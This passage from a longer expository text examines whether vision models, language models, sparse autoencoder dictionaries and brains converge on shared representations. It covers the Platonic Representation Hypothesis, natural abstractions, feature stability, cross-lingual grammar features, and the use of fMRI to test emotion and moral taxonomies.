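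To compare two models, researchers check which inputs produce similar activations in each model. Comparing the activations number by number would be meaningless, because training gives no single number a fixed role. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared these similarities using captioned images from Wikipedia.

1. They ran 1,024 captions through a language model and the matching images through a vision model.
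2. For each caption, they found the ten captions with the most similar activations. For each image, they found the ten most similar images.
3. They counted how many of the ten neighbours were the same items in both lists, divided by ten, and averaged over all the items.

If the caption and image of a lighthouse share two of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023). The highest average was 0.16, but language models that predicted text better tended to score higher. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

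Huh and colleagues explain these trends by proposing that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are two shadows of the same events.

They show how this could happen in an idealised world. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The best such model gives observations *a* and *b* the similarity

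log [P(*a* and *b* together) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + constant.

If snow appears in 1% of scenes, sledges in 1%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.9. If every scene produces exactly one image and one sentence, these frequencies are the same in images and text, so the image model and the text model learn the same similarities.

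Real images and sentences don't correspond exactly. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also point out that researchers often want AI to think like humans, and that this could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Some critics accept that the representations are similar but deny that they converge on a statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such a model, as Huh and colleagues define it, isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations.

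### How much of the similarity survives closer tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons unrelated models can look alike. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to match well by chance.

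To correct for both, they shuffled which caption went with which image and repeated the whole search, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of the overall layout of activations, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

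Two models that share nearest neighbours may still agree only roughly. Among 1,024 items, the picture nearest to a car may be any other car, because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a larger collection. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models fell much less.

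When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but organise the details differently. The link between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision model was also weaker than it had seemed, since recent language models that did better on reasoning tests were no longer more similar to the vision model.

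This limits how well such comparisons can test rival taxonomies, which mostly agree on broad categories. Any psychologist would separate a wedding from a funeral, but they disagree on details such as whether anger belongs with fear or with joy.

The choice of test items also affects how closely two models appear to align. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes a way to select individual images that raise or lower the measured alignment between vision and language models. A researcher comparing emotion taxonomies should use scenes that the taxonomies classify differently, and choose them before looking at either model.

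### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that the structure of the world will lead different minds to similar concepts. Wentworth (2021) proposed a programme to test it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hypothesis rests on the idea that most details of a system don't matter far away from it. To predict whether a gas will burst its container, for example, an engineer needs the temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, treat abstractions as summaries of this kind. They claim that most human concepts are such summaries and that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same ones.

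Each part could be false. A detailed simulation might show that distant effects usually depend on thousands of details. The useful summaries might exist but differ from human concepts, or capable learners might reliably form different summaries of the same environment. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. A researcher could use it to check whether anger was one of those abstractions without relying on a psychologist's list.

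A learner that lacks a concept doesn't refute the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of islanders near the equator who have never needed the concept of snow. But he also makes a claim that is easier to refute, that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. On this view, two people with an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different ones, although one of them may also distinguish several kinds of snow. If concepts of anger varied gradually from model to model, this would count against the claim for anger.

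Other commenters doubted that there is only one useful set of concepts. One gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands while tracking the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge. Another commenter thought "tree" was more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice", which may depend on human instincts and their evolutionary history. By that reasoning, we should expect less convergence on emotions and morals than on physical objects.

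*Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of this research, distinguishes between the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions and Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Experiments that compare models mostly bear on the first.

### Features that nobody labelled

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for convergence without starting from a human taxonomy. It learns a long list of features, called a dictionary, and represents each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. People name the features afterwards. If a model had one correct set of features, two dictionaries trained on it should contain the same ones.

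In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model. The dictionaries were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired features across the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

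Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations, on the same model and data with different random seeds. In one comparison, only 42% of the features were shared. With dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

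Other researchers have since found more stability:

| Study | What differed between dictionaries | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Random start | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random start | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Random start | About 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues, two embedding models | Size of the dictionary | About 70% |
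| Peng and colleagues, two embedding models | Training text | 26% to 59% |

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries and found that most features recurred either in nearly all of them (stable features) or in almost none (unstable features). Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, which more often responded to surface details, such as a string of letters inside a word.

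The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions changed. Two surveyors could similarly describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and southeast. One dictionary might describe feelings by pleasantness and arousal, and another by "pleasant and excited" and "pleasant and calm". Such a disagreement doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying structure, but it gives no reason to prefer either pair of dimensions.

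*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for language models with a suitable design. This is an average similarity, so it isn't comparable with the 42%. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

Too little training can also make features look unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one model, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The dictionaries trained on less data already reconstructed the activations fairly well, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features will recur.

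In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both, but would need separate words to describe either alone. The theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features common in both. In their experiments, 26% to 59% of features matched, while directions from principal component analysis mostly didn't.

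This is good evidence that dictionaries recover some stable structure. But each comparison used dictionaries of a single model, so it doesn't show that different models have the same features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one dictionary for four models. Given the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6). The overlap was just as high for a fifth model that wasn't used to train the dictionary. However, each model's activations first went through an adapter into a common space, and the adapters may have created some of the agreement.

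### One grammar in many languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same distinctions across languages within a model. The researchers studied Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which supports 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number or tense, they trained a probe on the model's middle layer, then found the 32 dictionary features that most influenced the probe.

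Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark gender. In the kind of discriminant comparison that Campbell and Fiske recommended, different concepts shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features. The overlap between masculine and singular was 40.6%, perhaps because words such as the French "il" mark both.

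Removing the multilingual features from Llama lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the quarter used most widely across languages lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounted for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues also steered translations with single features, often turning a singular into a plural, or a present tense into a past, without changing other grammatical concepts. Sometimes the intervention failed or produced nonsense.

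*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 503 features shared across languages among about 2 million in a smaller Llama model. This needn't conflict with the result from Brinkmann and colleagues, who examined only the features that mattered most to grammatical probes.

The multilingual features make it unlikely that the model learned "plural" only as a list of English word endings. But all the probes used labels from Universal Dependencies, so the experiment tested only one taxonomy across languages. It also compared languages inside a single network, which can save space by reusing what it has learned, so it provides less evidence about whether separate learners would arrive at the same grammar.

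### Why fourteen models may count as two

Results from several models are less independent than they look if the models trained on similar text. Suppose the results of any two models have a correlation of *r*. An average over *n* models is then only as precise as an average over

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models with moral foundations. If *r* were 0.5, those 14 would be worth about 1.9 independent models, and a thousand would be worth just under two. The true correlation is unknown, but it could easily be high, because half of the models were tuned versions of the other half.

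Finding the same distinction in more models of the same kind rules out some explanations, such as one model's random starting weights or a peculiarity of one company's design. The distinction could still come from a habit of human writers that all the models learned, such as making angry characters shout.

A model trained on different text would be more informative. For example, one trained only on text from 1980 or earlier couldn't have learned the distinction between loyalty and authority from writing about Moral Foundations Theory, though it could still have learned it from older writing about loyalty.

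A vision model trained without captions isn't trained on the word "angry", so if it grouped faces the way a language model groups stories, the match would be harder to explain by wording. But people choose which photographs to take and post, and Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data would be expected to produce broad agreement. A model trained only on heart rate, breathing and skin temperature would be even more independent of the language model's training data. If it separated anger from fear, it would provide the bodily evidence that Barrett found lacking.

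Discourse relations are harder to test this way because a photograph can't show the relation that "although" expresses. Speech recordings might help if speakers use a different intonation for a concession than for a plain contrast.

### Rival taxonomies in the brain

Brains also learn, and from much more than text. Most of the relevant studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain.

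In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) recorded brain responses to 2,185 short videos. In earlier work, viewers' reports of how these videos made them feel had distinguished at least 27 emotions. Horikawa and colleagues could predict dozens of emotions from brain activity. Each emotion involved a different arrangement of several brain regions. Emotion categories predicted the brain's responses better than affective dimensions such as valence did.

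This comparison is more direct than most of the work on language models, because both taxonomies were tested on the same responses to the same videos. It is evidence against the view that emotion in the brain consists only of valence and arousal. As in the comparison of moral theories, though, the longer list has an advantage unless both taxonomies are given the same number of predictors. A category may also predict well because it identifies what the video shows. Videos that disgust people tend to show similar things, so a brain area that responds to rotting food could help to predict disgust without representing the feeling.

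In *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect*, Bush, Inman and colleagues (2017) reliably predicted two dimensions of emotion, valence and arousal, from whole-brain activity in 32 healthy adults who were shown pictures. They tested each prediction on a person whose data they had left out of training. The study didn't compare these dimensions with emotion categories.

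Frederic Hopp and colleagues published a similar experiment on morality in 2023. They scanned the brains of 64 people while they judged short scenes in which somebody violates a moral foundation or merely a social convention. Compared with breaches of convention, moral violations engaged brain areas that people also use to think about other people's minds. The finer patterns of activity differed between foundations and varied with the person's politics.

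The result resembles the one for language models, where the directions for different foundations are distinct but have something in common. A harm-based theory can explain both results in the same way.

Some researchers compare brains with models directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the work of Huh and colleagues that, if brains share the representation on which models converge, larger models and models trained on more kinds of task should resemble brains more closely. Finding this pattern would be only weak evidence that brains share the representation, because larger models are also better at imitating human writing, which human brains produced.

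### How a taxonomy shapes its own test

Neuroscientists call a taxonomy of mental processes a cognitive ontology. According to *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, it formally describes the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. One example is the Cognitive Atlas, which the psychologist Russell Poldrack helped create. Researchers use these ontologies to combine results from many imaging studies, and some hope to use the results to revise the ontologies.

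Poldrack has also warned against inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Suppose a region is active in 80% of studies of fear and 60% of studies of other things. If the probability of fear was 50% beforehand, activity in the region raises it only to 57% (80 ÷ 140). This calculation also assumes that the studies labelled "fear" all studied the same thing.

Whether they did is what Francken, Slors and Craver call the operationalization problem. As *Language and/or memory* explains, researchers can observe a capacity only through the tasks they use to measure it. This leads back to the circle described earlier, in which they have to choose the tasks before they know the mechanism.

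In experiments on emotion, the choice of stimuli can also favor one taxonomy. A researcher who believes in categories might collect videos of many different emotions, including awe, disgust and nostalgia, which gives categories more differences to explain. One who believes in dimensions might choose pictures that vary evenly from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to exciting, and these may include no two emotions with the same valence and arousal. Each researcher could get accurate predictions and conclude that the brain follows the taxonomy she started with.

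They could exchange collections. Each would settle her predictions using her own collection, then test them on brain responses to the other's. A third collection could contain scenes of anger and fear with equal ratings for valence and arousal, so those two dimensions alone couldn't explain a difference in brain responses to the two emotions.

### Combining recurrence with transfer

If a direction for anger transfers from emotion words to appraisals in one model but disappears when researchers retrain that model from a new random start, it is probably an accident of training. If a direction recurs in ten models but only on stories sorted by emotion words, it may follow a cue in those stories. Varying both the model and the taxonomy is therefore better than repeatedly varying only one.

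A researcher could change both the learner and the taxonomy. Suppose she has recordings of 200 real arguments. She runs a language model on the transcripts, with emotion words removed, and scores each one using a direction for anger that she found from stories labelled by emotion. She then runs a second model, trained only on sound, on the recordings, filtered to make the words unintelligible. She scores these using a direction for blame, found from other recordings that listeners had rated for how much the speaker blamed somebody. If the two sets of scores agree on which arguments are angry, and agree less on which are frightened or sad, shared wording can't explain the result, though shared conventions about how angry people should talk and sound still could.

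A researcher would have to intervene on either model's activations to learn whether it uses the distinction, and study what causes anger in people to learn whether anger is a natural kind. Recurrence alone would not show that it is, because a convention can also recur almost everywhere. The seven-day week appears in models trained on dozens of languages and is familiar to billions of people, but no astronomical cycle lasts exactly seven days.
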